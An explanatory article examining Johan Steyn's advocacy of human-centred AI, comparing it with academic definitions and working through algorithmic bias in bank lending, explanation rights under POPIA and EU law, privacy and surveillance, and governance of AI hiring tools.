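# Johan Steyn on human-centred and ethical AI

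## Who Johan Steyn is and what he means by human-centred AI

Johan Steyn is a South African consultant, speaker and columnist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for business readers. He calls himself a "human-centred AI advocate". Broadly, human-centred AI is the view that people should judge AI by what it does for them and remain in charge of it. Researchers, technology companies and the European Union also use the phrase, but they differ on what it requires. Steyn has explained his version piecemeal in newspaper columns, interviews and conference talks.

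### Career and commercial interest

Steyn came to human-centred AI from the technology industry. An early profile, ITWeb's *Johan Steyn*, describes him as an AI "enthusiast" who spent two decades in computer hardware distribution, software development and mobile phones, and then worked on process innovation at the consultancy IQ Business. A 2022 conference biography, PURCO SA's *Johan Steyn*, calls him an AI and automation "thought leader" and adds senior roles at the bank Nedbank and at the consultancies Accenture and PwC. The human-centred label had appeared by March 2023, when Milpark Business School published his answers to an audience's questions as *MBS presents the Q&A on AI with Prof. Johan Steyn* (2023).

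He now runs AIforBusiness.net, which carries his articles, newsletter and videos. He writes a column for the newspaper Business Day and contributes to ITWeb, a technology news site. On his podcast, *AI for Business*, he reads his published articles aloud and replays radio interviews and training webinars. It had reached episode 206 by June 2025, according to Audible's listing. He also convenes a course at the University of Cape Town's Graduate School of Business. In 2021 he chaired the AI and robotics group of the Institute of Information Technology Professionals South Africa, according to a webinar notice (IITPSA, 2021). Antony Makins appears to have since taken over that post, as Regenesys' *Antony Makins* names him as chairman.

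Steyn has advised on a national AI strategy. According to the notes to a podcast interview, PROpulsion's *AI Trends and Challenges for the Future with Johan Steyn* (2024), he has been on working groups with two state bodies, the National Advisory Council on Innovation and the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR). It is hard to tell how far he shaped the results. In April 2026 the government withdrew a draft AI policy because several academic citations in it were apparently invented by AI, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026). Benjamin Rosman now chairs the panel advising on the redraft, according to TechCentral's *Benjamin Rosman on SA's AI policy, jobs and rogue AI* (2026).

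Most accounts of Steyn's career are publicity, such as Tredger's (2025) *AI guru Johan Steyn to MC ITWeb AI Summit 2026*. The biographies repeat the same award from a British magazine and the same nomination for IT Personality of the Year in nearly the same words, which suggests a common text, probably his own. They disagree about whether he is still a research fellow at Stellenbosch University. BusinessLIVE's *Johan Steyn* says he "is" one, and SwissCognitive's *Johan Steyn* says he "now serves" as one. HDS Entertainment's booking agency profile, *Johan Steyn*, calls him a former fellow, and his contributor page at ITWeb also puts the fellowship in the past. Most likely, the fellowship has ended and some pages are out of date.

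Steyn sells talks, training and advice on the subject he campaigns about. Clients can book him through HDS Entertainment for keynotes on "Human-Centred AI" and "Responsible AI & AI Ethics". The agency's list of past corporate clients includes large South African banks as well as Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business, all three of which sell AI. This gives him a reason to keep his message acceptable to companies that want to use AI, though it doesn't make him wrong. Listeners can expect to hear more about using AI well than about refusing it. Even so, he sometimes tells clients not to buy it. "If you're not using Excel properly yet, don't even look at AI," he told PROpulsion.

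### Two laws and a technical problem

Steyn constantly refers to two laws in his work. The Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), South Africa's data protection law, limits how organisations may collect and use information about people. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. It took effect on 1 August 2024, and South African companies active in the European market have to comply with it, as listeners to Steyn's podcast AI for Business heard that month.

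Algorithmic bias is a system's tendency to treat some groups worse for reasons unrelated to the matter being decided. Refusing a loan because of where an applicant lives could be an example. In the PROpulsion interview, Steyn describes a bank that wants its customers, 600,000 of them, sorted into family units so that it can sell them products. If the person building the system thinks of a family as a man and a woman, perhaps with children, the software will build that assumption into the bank's decisions unless a colleague asks about single parents, same-sex couples and people without children. Steyn therefore wants teams to include people from different cultures, and legal, personnel and finance staff alongside the technologists. He also wants customers to have a voice.

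### What Steyn means by the phrase

In the same interview, Steyn gave his plainest definition of "human-centered AI advocate", saying he is "not necessarily super excited about the tech itself". He described his work as closer to philosophy and ethics, concerned with what will happen to people, above all children, as the technology advances. He said he often speaks more as the father of a ten-year-old than as an AI specialist. He thinks AI should "serve humans" and that this requires spreading control of it more widely, because a few companies such as Google and OpenAI hold most of the power.

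Steyn's worry about AI predates the label "human-centred". In June 2021 he wrote in *Artificial intelligence has a place in the dusty streets of rural SA* that AI filled him with both hope and horror. He hoped for longer lives, better health, new jobs and social equality. He was horrified by weapons, deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) and the theft and misuse of personal data, all of which he called "already a reality". He judges AI here only by what it does to people, and the column's title includes the rural poor among those who should benefit. This is a recognisably human-centred position, though most enthusiasts and most critics of AI could agree with it.

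Steyn planned to go further in a talk the following year by putting the decisions in order. *BI Summit to delve into digital ethics and responsible AI* (Doyle, 2022) previewed his session at a Johannesburg conference and reported that he would explain why "we should forget the tech" and begin with an ethical and philosophical agreement. The wording is Doyle's, and the preview shows only what Steyn planned to argue. Under his plan, a society would first settle what it will accept, and governments would then legislate on personal data and the business use of AI. Steyn also meant to discuss facial recognition, social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour) and devices that connect brains to computers, and to argue that these invasive technologies need a collective response.

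Putting ethics first is sensible advice if people can agree on what is ethical, and Steyn's own views show how hard that is. In 2024 he told PROpulsion that the police "should be using this technology like crazy", and he suggested scanning talk on the internet and WhatsApp for signs of an uprising, without infringing on privacy. Moments later he objected that a security camera filming him in the street without consent breaks the law, since his face is his private data. Both positions put people first, by protecting them from violence in one case and from being watched in the other. Being human-centred doesn't settle which protection a government should prioritise, or how anyone could scan private messages without intruding on privacy.

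Steyn gives two reasons for putting people at the centre, and the second is weaker. In *Beyond algorithms*, Steyn (2024) wrote that human workers remain important because of their "intrinsic worth and irreplaceable qualities". Intrinsic worth is a moral claim that does not depend on what machines can do. The irreplaceable qualities he named were empathy, creativity and emotional intelligence, which let staff grasp a customer's subtler needs and deliver service that AI "cannot yet emulate". By writing "yet", Steyn allows that AI might do so later. If a chatbot came to handle an upset customer better than a tired clerk does, the second reason would fail, leaving only the moral claim. Steyn would do better to rest his case on that claim from the start.

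### The barefoot boy and the danger of enthusiasm

Steyn's most specific idea is a test for regulation. In an interview with ITWeb, apparently from 2024, he criticised a draft national AI plan as vague and too academic, although he himself advised the CSIR's National AI Working Group. He feared that the plan would lead mainly to more papers and conference talks. If the work on regulation does not change the life of a little boy running barefoot in Soweto, the large township outside Johannesburg, within a few years, Steyn asked, "then what are we doing?"

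The test is meaningful because it concerns someone who is not a customer of any AI company and may never have used an AI product, and because it puts results ahead of documents. Steyn calls POPIA great legislation, for example, but complains that enforcing it takes too long. He did not say, however, which change in the boy's life would count. He mentioned to PROpulsion cheaper scans for tuberculosis, drones that carry blood to rural areas, lessons fitted to each pupil and chatbots in African languages. Regulation alone delivers none of these, since they also need money, clinics and electricity. The boy's life might also improve or worsen for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, so a fair version of the test would compare him with a similar child under different rules. As Steyn states it, the test is more useful for identifying an empty policy than for choosing between two serious ones.

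In the same conversation, Steyn warned that over-enthusiasm about AI is potentially more dangerous than fear of it. As ITWeb paraphrased him, some people's fear has subsided and given way to a belief that AI can solve every problem in a business, including culture and leadership. He made a similar point in his own words to PROpulsion, saying that companies should start with the business case and that toxic leadership or a staff that hates its work is not a technological problem.

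Steyn's warning is hard to fault as advice to managers, but it is weaker as a ranking of dangers. He gave no evidence for the comparison, and in the PROpulsion interview he said that he leans towards the negative side himself. He worried there that South Africa's jobless number could double within five years and lead to hunger and unrest, which would be far worse than a failed software project. The warning makes most sense as a claim about attitudes, that a frightened company hesitates while an enthusiastic one hands over decisions it has not thought through.

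### How researchers use the term

In research, human-centred AI began as a position on design. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, criticised a 1978 scale of automation that engineers still relied on. Its ten levels run from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human, so every gain in automation reduces human control. Shneiderman argued that the two can vary independently and that designers should usually seek "high levels of human control AND high levels of automation". A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control of the incision.

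The scheme also has exceptions. An airbag has to act before anyone could approve it, so full computer control is right. People play the piano for the sake of mastering it, so automation would defeat the purpose. Too much automation or too much human control can kill. As an example of excessive automation, Shneiderman cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers trusted an automatic system so completely that they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. He approves of devices that stop a drunk driver from starting a car because they limit dangerous human control. He also wanted institutional safeguards around the design: audit trails like an aircraft's flight recorder, internal boards to review failures, and independent oversight by regulators, auditors and insurers.

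The term keeps this core meaning in current research. Xu (2026) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* that developers must build AI for and with people, so that it strengthens human abilities and does not replace them. Researchers still disagree about whether an AI system can be a teammate. Shneiderman says it cannot, while Xu accepts some collaboration as long as people lead and keep final authority.

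Steyn shares the aim but says much less about how to achieve it. In *Navigating the move from AI adoption to dependency* (Steyn, 2026), he calls for "humans in strategic control", but the phrase doesn't distinguish how much human control an airbag needs from how much an aeroplane needs. He does ask about things that a design framework can miss. For example, a bank's system could give its operator excellent control and keep perfect records but still do nothing for a family in Soweto.

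### Guest's objection

The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest doubts that the label "human-centred" is informative on its own. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2026) argues that all AI is centred on people because all of it involves human cognition. The July 2025 preprint (Guest, 2025) defines AI as any relationship that hands a machine or algorithm "some part, however small, of human cognitive labour". This includes the abacus and the alarm clock, which replaced the knocker-upper, a person paid to wake workers. If every AI system is human-centred in this sense, the label does not distinguish one from another, so an advocate has to say what the system does to the people involved.

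Guest describes three possibilities. Enhancement builds a skill, as the abacus does for mental arithmetic. Replacement takes over a task but leaves the person's abilities about the same, as a calculator does for an adult who can already add. Displacement erodes skill and hides the labour behind the machine. The same calculator causes displacement when a child uses it to avoid learning addition. Guest classes large language models, image generators and chatbots as displacement, partly because they depend on poorly paid workers, many in the Global South, whom users never see.

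That verdict on current AI is too sweeping. The calculator example shows that a tool's effect depends on who uses it and what they already know. The same should hold for a language model, which may affect an experienced lawyer checking a draft differently from a student who never learns to write one. Guest reaches the verdict by analysing the relationship, without measuring the effects on different users. The demand behind it is still valid, though, and it applies to Steyn. He says that AI should serve humans but rarely says which skills it should leave intact. In his 2024 interviews, he also does not mention the workers who label data and correct chatbots, despite his concern with who benefits.

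The gap is clearest on jobs. Steyn told PROpulsion that a company might soon need one data clerk instead of five, in a country where, by his figure, each wage earner supports eight or nine other people. He raised the idea of a rule to stop firms from automating away more than a tenth of their workforce, but asked how they would then compete with foreign rivals. "I don't know what government can do," he said. Shneiderman's framework would not settle the question either, because a system could be reliable and fully under the remaining clerk's control even though the other four had lost their jobs.

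## Bias, explanation and privacy in automated decisions

Steyn's clearest example of AI wronging an individual is a bank loan. In a conference talk reported in *South Africa must make moves on AI regulation* (Mzekandaba, 2024), he imagined applying for a loan and being "declined by an AI". He said such systems are biased and can exclude people for their gender, their ethnicity or the part of town they come from, none of which has anything to do with their finances. He wanted banks to be required to explain how the algorithm reached its conclusion, a principle he called "visibility".

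### From past loans to a refusal

A bank that automates lending starts with records of past applications. Its developers use them to fit a statistical model that links applicants' details to some outcome. The model scores each new applicant, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off.

If developers train a lending model on repayment records, it estimates risk, but if they train it on past loan officers' decisions, it copies the officers, including their prejudices. Aspen Institute's *Fix AI's Racist, Sexist Bias*, an opinion piece by an entrepreneur whom South Africa's main banks had turned down, describes banks there training AI on officers' decisions. The writer feared that her own rejection would count against other black women. Banks rarely publish their models, so outsiders can't easily check how common this practice is. Repayment records are also incomplete, because a bank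 never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The obvious remedy is to delete gender and ethnicity from the data, but this fails when another detail carries the same information. Take some invented numbers. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in district X. The model has no data on group membership. It approves 70% of applicants from X and 30% of applicants from elsewhere. The approval rates are then:

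- Group A: (0.8 × 70%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 56% + 6% = 62%
- Group B: (0.2 × 70%) + (0.8 × 30%) = 14% + 24% = 38%

The whole gap of 24 percentage points comes from the address. In South Africa, where apartheid law assigned neighbourhoods by race, an address can be a very good stand-in for ethnicity. Deleting the district may not help either, because an applicant's school, employer or usual shops can reveal it. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral-looking criterion disadvantages a protected group. IT-Online, writing about employment law, considers it the kind of discrimination AI is most likely to produce.

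The gap doesn't prove bias by itself. If applicants from both areas repay equally often, the bank is turning away good customers because of where they live, which is Steyn's complaint. But if 70% of applicants from X would repay and only 30% of the others would, the address would be real evidence of risk. To approve both groups at equal rates, the bank would then have to refuse sound borrowers in group A or lend to people in group B who can't repay. The difference in risk might itself be a legacy of discrimination. Steyn's example covers only the easier case, in which the reason for refusal has nothing to do with money.

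Evidence from Britain suggests that machine learning mostly preserves existing unfairness in credit scoring. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Bono, Croxson and Giles simulated a switch from logistic regression, an older statistical method, to machine learning, using the credit files of 800,000 UK borrowers. The new models were more accurate, and they neither amplified nor removed bias, as measured by accuracy and error rates for each group. Lenders can also use AI to find old bias. *AI can make bank loans more fair*, from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, describes a lender that discovered women had needed to earn 30% more than men, on average, to get loans of the same size. The lender rebalanced its past data before building the new model.

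### Whether the team is to blame

Steyn traces bias largely to the people who build the software. In *AI projects lack diversity, and that is a major problem*, Steyn (2022) wrote that a few engineers in the IT department usually run AI projects, and that their reading of the data "will inevitably favour people similar to its creators". He wanted teams of several genders and ethnicities, preferably from different parts of the world. Mark Nasila, chief analytics officer in First National Bank's risk office, expressed a similar view in *South African technology, business leaders push for diversity in AI* (Carew, 2020), saying that trust in AI depends largely on a diverse team.

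Steyn misstated the diversity figures in his column, writing that Google hires 10% of female AI researchers and Facebook 15%. The AI Now Institute's *Discriminating Systems* (2019) reported that women made up 10% of Google's AI research staff and 15% of Facebook's. Women were underrepresented, but that doesn't show that unbalanced teams cause biased software.

In the same column, Steyn names unrepresentative data as a second cause. A face recognition system trained mainly on pictures of white men will do worse with everyone else, and a hiring system trained on past appointments may favour applicants who resemble existing staff. So a bank that hires a more varied team but keeps training its system on the same loan records may still get the same refusals.

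*Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (Cowgill et al., 2020) describes an experiment that separated the effects of programmers and data on algorithmic bias. The researchers had about 400 engineers write algorithms to predict people's performance in mathematics, and randomly varied the engineers' data, incentives and guidance. Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women or engineers from minorities wrote less biased code. However, engineers from the same group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved the results.

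This weakens Steyn's "inevitably" but leaves a decent case for mixed teams, because their members make different mistakes. The engineers in the experiment were also given a ready-made task. In a bank, somebody first has to decide what to predict and what counts as a family. Steyn's story about sorting customers into family units shows how a narrow team can go wrong at that stage. His diagnosis is better at explaining who will notice a problem than where most bias comes from.

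His most personal example also involves bias that comes from the data. In *Left behind*, a column from February 2023, Steyn described searching Google for pictures of robots with his adopted son, who is of African descent. "Daddy, why do all the robots look like you and not like me?" the boy asked. Illustrators and film-makers had depicted robots as white for decades, so a more diverse team at Google would still have had mostly white robots to index. Developers of image generators bear more responsibility for the images their systems produce. Researchers writing in The Conversation made more than 100 images of journalists and other media workers with the generator Midjourney, and found much the same biases six months apart. They attributed such default tendencies to the algorithm's design or a lack of diversity in its training data.

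Steyn told Milpark Business School in March 2023 that bias in data sets will always be a problem. "I do not think we can eradicate it 100%," he said. Tshilidzi Marwala, writing for the United Nations University, agrees that some bias remains even with diverse data and diverse teams. Marwala's example is language technology for the Ju/'Hoansi San, a southern African people of 50,000 to 75,000. The loan numbers suggest another reason some bias remains. When risk differs between groups, a bank can't both approve the groups equally often and treat equally risky applicants alike. Reducing bias therefore means choosing which kind to reduce, and Steyn doesn't say which he would choose.

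By August 2024, Steyn was writing about misunderstanding as well as unfair treatment. He began *Symbolism and sensitivity* with the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, where some viewers saw a scene with Bacchus, the god of festivity, as mocking Christian symbols. He warned that chatbots could offend in the same way by using slang that is out of place in a culture, and he asked developers to bring in cultural experts and adapt products to local etiquette as well as language.

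He added that users may credit human-like software with intentions and self-awareness that it doesn't have, much as viewers read a hidden meaning into the ceremony. The comparison is a little off, because the ceremony had human directors whose intentions viewers could guess rightly or wrongly. The warning is still useful for the loan case, where a customer who thinks the AI disliked her may blame the software even though the bank chose the data, the model and the cut-off.

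### What the bank has to explain

In *The computer says 'no'*, Steyn introduced automated decisions with the example of Carol Beer, a bank clerk in the television comedy *Little Britain*. She types in each customer's request and announces, without emotion or explanation, that the computer says no.

Steyn writes in *The Right to Explainability* that the bank could give the applicant a better answer by naming the specific factors that led it to refuse the loan, such as the ratio of her income to her debts. He recommends two techniques for finding those factors. SHAP divides the difference between an applicant's score and the average score among the details that produced it. LIME changes the applicant's details slightly, measures how the score changes, and fits a simpler model that approximates the complex one for cases like hers.

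Both techniques help, but neither shows that a decision was fair. In the invented example, SHAP might correctly show that the applicant lost most of her points for living outside district X. But she would need a comparison across many applicants to learn that the bank approves 62% of one group and 38% of the other. A dishonest lender could also manipulate the explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race while both techniques attributed their decisions to harmless factors.

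South African law already gives the applicant some protection, although Steyn told his 2024 audience that the country was nowhere on AI regulation. Section 71 of POPIA restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or other substantial effects on a person. Its exception for contracts applies if the bank grants the customer's request or takes appropriate measures to protect her interests. If the bank refuses her request, it has to rely on the protective measures. It must let her make representations and give her enough information about the underlying logic to do so.

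Novazi (2025) argues in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA* that this falls short of a clear right to an explanation. A general description of how the system works may not explain why it turned the applicant down. Lawyers also disagree about whether section 71 forbids such decisions outright or only lets people object to them, a right that is of little use to someone who doesn't know that software made the decision.

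The word "solely" is a bigger weakness. If a clerk approves whatever the software recommends, the bank can argue that a person took part and that section 71 doesn't apply. Novazi cites European guidance under which the human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and wants South Africa to add an explicit right to an explanation. South Africa's National Credit Act partly fills the gap by letting a consumer ask a lender for the dominant reason for a refusal in writing, whether a person or a machine made the decision. However, "low credit score" might count as a reason, and it would explain little.

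In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. This makes it harder for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee sign off on the result. In February 2025 the same court ruled on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a contract costing ten euros a month. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complicated formula isn't enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result may be. If the company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court has to weigh them against the customer's rights.

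This comes close to the visibility Steyn asked for, but it is based on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and covers only automated decisions. *AI & Privacy* (2025), the legal publisher Juta's write-up of a webinar where Steyn was one of four panellists, describes a European ruling, apparently this one. It describes the ruling more broadly, as a right to explanations when AI makes decisions that affect people.

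The EU AI Act, which Steyn had in mind in 2024, adds a separate right in Article 86. People can ask for a clear account of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, and the right also covers decisions that are only partly automated. But an amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A refused borrower probably can't rely on the new right before then.

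Once the South African applicant has a reason for the decision, she can challenge that reason under POPIA, which requires personal information to be adequate, relevant and not excessive. She could argue that her district, unlike her debts, is not relevant. Pansy Tlakula, who chairs the country's Information Regulator, stressed at a webinar in May 2026 that AI has to comply with POPIA. According to Juta's *POPIA and AI* (2026), she warned that inaccurate, incomplete or outdated data can lead to discriminatory outcomes.

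### Fairness against privacy

A bank has to know who belongs to which group to find out whether it treats groups unequally. POPIA classes race as special personal information and restricts its use, with an exception for measures that protect people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination. More data may also make a credit model more accurate while exposing more of the customer's life. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2022) lists this tension among the risks of machine learning in lending. Steyn objects to bias and to the "large amount of data being harvested from clients and citizens", but he doesn't discuss what happens when correcting bias requires collecting some of that data.

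In *Objects of scrutiny*, Steyn (2021) wrote that facial recognition works poorly on women's faces and darker skin, and that suppliers often keep their formulas secret and don't reveal how they store biometric data. He expected systems to catalogue people's walk, gestures and body language as well. Developers could reduce the errors by collecting more pictures of dark-skinned women. That would lead to fewer false matches, but it would also let cameras track these women more reliably. Steyn's privacy objection would therefore remain even if the bias were eliminated.

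Steyn has worried mostly about the state. In a September 2022 column, he quoted George Orwell's description of the telescreen, which picks up every sound its owner makes. In *Democracy at risk*, Steyn (2024) suspected that any government's main aim is its own re-election and feared that AI surveillance would help it manipulate opinion. He criticised South Africa's interception law, Rica, for "minimal oversight" and warned that AI surveillance could deepen inequality into what some call "digital apartheid". His complaint about oversight has a sound basis. Rica does require a judge's permission to intercept communications, but the Constitutional Court found its safeguards inadequate in 2021. The claim about manipulation is less well supported, since the column gives no South African example of a government using AI in this way.

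Private companies may be the more pressing problem. The Legal Resources Centre's *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology in South Africa* (2024) quotes the journalists Karen Hao and Heidi Swart, who described an "entirely privatized mass surveillance operation" built by a security industry that high crime had helped shape. The police can also benefit from such networks. *Comparative view on the use of facial recognition technology by law enforcement* discusses cameras belonging to the company Vumacam and the danger of function creep, in which a system installed for one purpose is gradually used for others. Steyn named corporations alongside the police in 2021, but his 2024 column is almost entirely about governments.

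Function creep also separates a credit score from the social scoring that Steyn planned to discuss in 2022. A credit score estimates whether someone will repay a loan, whereas a social score can affect parts of life unrelated to the conduct it rates. *The discontent of social scoring through state surveillance*, a University of Cape Town paper on China's system, warns of lost privacy, unfair treatment of minorities and oppression of political opponents. A bank that refused loans because of customers' friends or political posts would be moving towards social scoring, even if the posts helped to predict repayment.

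Asked in March 2023 whether it was safe to put sensitive data into ChatGPT, Steyn wrongly told Milpark Business School that the chatbot did not keep user data beyond a single session and that nobody else would have access to it. At the time, OpenAI told users on its help page that its trainers might review their conversations to improve its systems, and that it could not delete specific prompts. Later that month, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's past chats, which OpenAI must have stored. In April the company let users switch off their chat history, but even then it kept new conversations for 30 days.

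The answer seems to confuse the model's memory with the company's records. ChatGPT generally couldn't use an earlier conversation in a new one, but OpenAI still had the text. The answer also opens with "As an AI language model", a stock phrase of ChatGPT's at the time, so ChatGPT may have helped to write it. Steyn did go on to advise against sharing confidential information online, but a bank clerk who read only the first paragraph might have pasted customers' loan files into ChatGPT.

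## What he asks organisations to do, and how people stay in control

Steyn gives most of his advice to managers, who decide, for example, whether a bank clerk may paste loan files into a chatbot. In the order a manager would apply it, the advice starts with a business case, continues with ethical principles and risk controls, and ends with a warning about relying on AI too heavily. A tool that screens job applicants is a good test of this advice because Steyn has suggested AI for recruitment and researchers have measured what people do when such a tool advises them.

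### The business case

Steyn told a webinar held by the IT professionals' institute IITPSA that companies should not deploy AI without a solid business case, according to the trade site Channelwise. The event listing, IITPSA's *Business Functions ready for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the date as Wednesday 29 April, which points to 2020. Steyn said AI "may not be right for every business right now". To deploy it, a company also needs mature processes, usable data and the right skills, and it has to understand the problem it wants to solve and the legal implications.

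An employer thinking of buying a screening tool would therefore start by identifying what is wrong with its hiring. If good candidates drop out because managers take six weeks to arrange interviews, sorting CVs faster won't help. The employer also shouldn't ask a chatbot to make the case for the tool. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of language models' leanings on workplace questions, found that the models' answers uniformly favoured using AI in hiring.

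Steyn knew that many employees fear AI will replace them, so he recommended a small pilot that "proves it doesn't threaten jobs". But a fairly run pilot might show that it does, as his later remark about data clerks suggests. If the savings come from employing fewer recruiters, the employer should tell the recruiters before the pilot starts. His advice on suppliers is sounder. He said companies should find out who will own the intellectual property and whether the supplier will train their staff.

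### Principles and risk controls

In *AI requires balancing ethics and innovation*, a 2023 column, Steyn asked organisations to adopt ethical principles, set up review boards, put human-centred design first and address competing ethical concerns. For the screening tool, one principle might be that the employer rejects nobody for reasons unrelated to the job. The review board could test this by comparing how often the tool shortlists equally qualified men and women, and refuse to approve the tool if it failed. Human-centred design might give rejected applicants a way to reach a person.

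Fairness would conflict with privacy almost at once, as it does when a bank checks its lending for bias. The Danish job portal Jobindex stopped asking job seekers for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters couldn't take it into account. When Kaya and Bogers (2026) checked the portal for bias in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, they had to infer many people's gender from their first names.

Steyn wrote in *Ethics and innovation*, an April 2024 column, that debate about ethics was often becoming "a stumbling block rather than a stepping stone" to innovation. However, a review board with real power will sometimes have to obstruct innovation.

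Later that month he published his most detailed advice, *From regulation to implementation*, with the commercial lawyer Monisha Prem and Greg Serandos, a co-founder of the African Academy of AI. Steyn, Prem and Serandos (2024) warned that employees and customers already use AI and may be exposing confidential data. They wanted companies to fit AI into the way they already manage operational risk, allowing for local limits such as weak infrastructure. Under this approach, a company would map, plan, test and validate its systems before and after deployment, govern its data, and keep detailed technical documentation.

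The employer with the screening tool would begin by listing the harm it could do, such as marking down women who took a career break. Data governance would cover which past applications the supplier trained the tool on and who may see the new ones. The documentation would record the tool's purpose, version and known weaknesses. Before launch, the employer could run the tool on old applications and compare its choices with those of experienced recruiters. It would have to repeat the tests once the tool is in use, since the mix of applicants changes and suppliers update their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in real use, which found worrying patterns in how they reject candidates.

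The article recommends two international standards but gives the wrong number for the second. The standard on AI risk management is ISO/IEC 23894, not 24893. The article also lists "revenue management systems" as part of quality management, which is almost certainly a mistake for "risk management systems".

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its AI. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess the risks, consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, choose controls, and justify leaving out any control on the standard's list. It must then monitor the results, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can certify the management system, but the certificate doesn't show that a particular screening tool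 is fair.

ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, so a company can follow it but can't get certified against it. It adapts ISO's general risk management method to AI. The company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats the risks, and keeps monitoring them throughout the system's life. Neither standard sets how large a gap between men and women is acceptable, so the review board would still have to decide that.

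### Reading candidates' faces

These controls should have stopped one idea from the 2020 webinar. Channelwise listed scanning candidates' social media feeds and monitoring their micro-expressions during interviews among the gains for recruitment. Micro-expressions are fleeting facial movements that some people believe reveal hidden feelings. The wording is the reporter's, and Steyn may have been describing what vendors offered. A year later he published his concerns about systems that catalogue people's gestures and body language.

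The EU has since banned AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is part of the AI Act and took effect in February 2025. The Act doesn't explicitly include job interviews in the workplace, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* extend the ban to candidates because employers have power over them too. The Act's preamble also raises doubts about the science, since people express emotion differently across cultures and situations.

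The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, so it does not apply to software that judges a candidate's mood from the text of her posts. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, it is unclear whether the ban covers products that detect emotion only as a secondary function, such as meeting transcribers, or tools that infer intentions. A vendor might try to sell a face-reading tool as a test of whether a candidate means to stay in the job.

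A strong business case wouldn't have made the tool lawful in Europe or its readings reliable. Steyn told the webinar audience to consider the law, but an employer following his advice should do that before paying for a pilot.

### How use becomes dependency

"Adoption is a choice; dependency is a constraint," Steyn wrote in a February 2026 article. He describes a gradual shift into dependency that nobody quite decides on. Employees use AI regularly, often before their employer has rules for it, and managers adjust their processes and expectations to its output. Models meant to speed up routine work then come to be used for risk warnings, performance assessments and forecasts. Once they outperform people on speed or volume, relying on them becomes a habit, "even when the context demands human judgement".

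Steyn doesn't explain why speed would weaken judgement, but workload is a likely reason. Suppose a recruiter spends three minutes on each of 400 applications, or 20 hours in all. Her company buys a tool that ranks them in seconds, and it cuts her time to two hours. She may still overrule the tool, but she now has 18 seconds per applicant. If the company has also given her other work to fill the saved time, going back to three minutes each would mean hiring someone.

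He considers South African firms especially vulnerable, because skills shortages and competition encourage shortcuts. They may also come to depend on foreign vendors, cloud services and models they can't inspect. He expects this dependence to grow as more data centres open locally, since companies will run more of their work on AI.

Steyn asks leaders whether they are equipped to challenge a recommendation that conflicts with their knowledge, ethics or long-term strategy, and whether decision rights have shifted to the models. An employer that uses AI to screen job applications could check by counting how often its recruiters overrule the tool. If they almost never do, either the tool is excellent or nobody is checking it. To find out which, the employer could have other recruiters assess a sample of the same applications without seeing the tool's ranking.

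The article's statistics are weaker than its argument. Steyn gives no source for his statement that more than 92% of local businesses see AI as integral to their strategy. The figure probably comes from a survey by Dell, which sells equipment for AI. IT-Online reported that Dell questioned 2,850 people but only 50 in South Africa, so 92% amounts to 46 people. Even if Dell had picked the 50 at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%.

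In the same survey, 94% of South African companies said they struggled to integrate AI fully into their operations, which fits poorly with the idea that they can no longer do without it. Figures on actual use are also lower. Mzekandaba (2025), in *GenAI becomes 'fastest-moving' digital trend in corporate SA*, reported that 67% of large enterprises had adopted generative AI, up from 45% a year earlier. Steyn also gives no source for a forecast that more than half of AI initiatives worldwide risk failing, or for his claim that only a minority of workplaces have basic AI governance. Many South African companies may be heading for dependency, but these figures don't show that they are already dependent.

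### Whether a human reviewer helps

Steyn wants organisations to keep people in "strategic control" and to train teams to know when to reject a model's output. Experiments suggest this is hard. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen equally qualified men of different races for 16 kinds of job, with simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). With a biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

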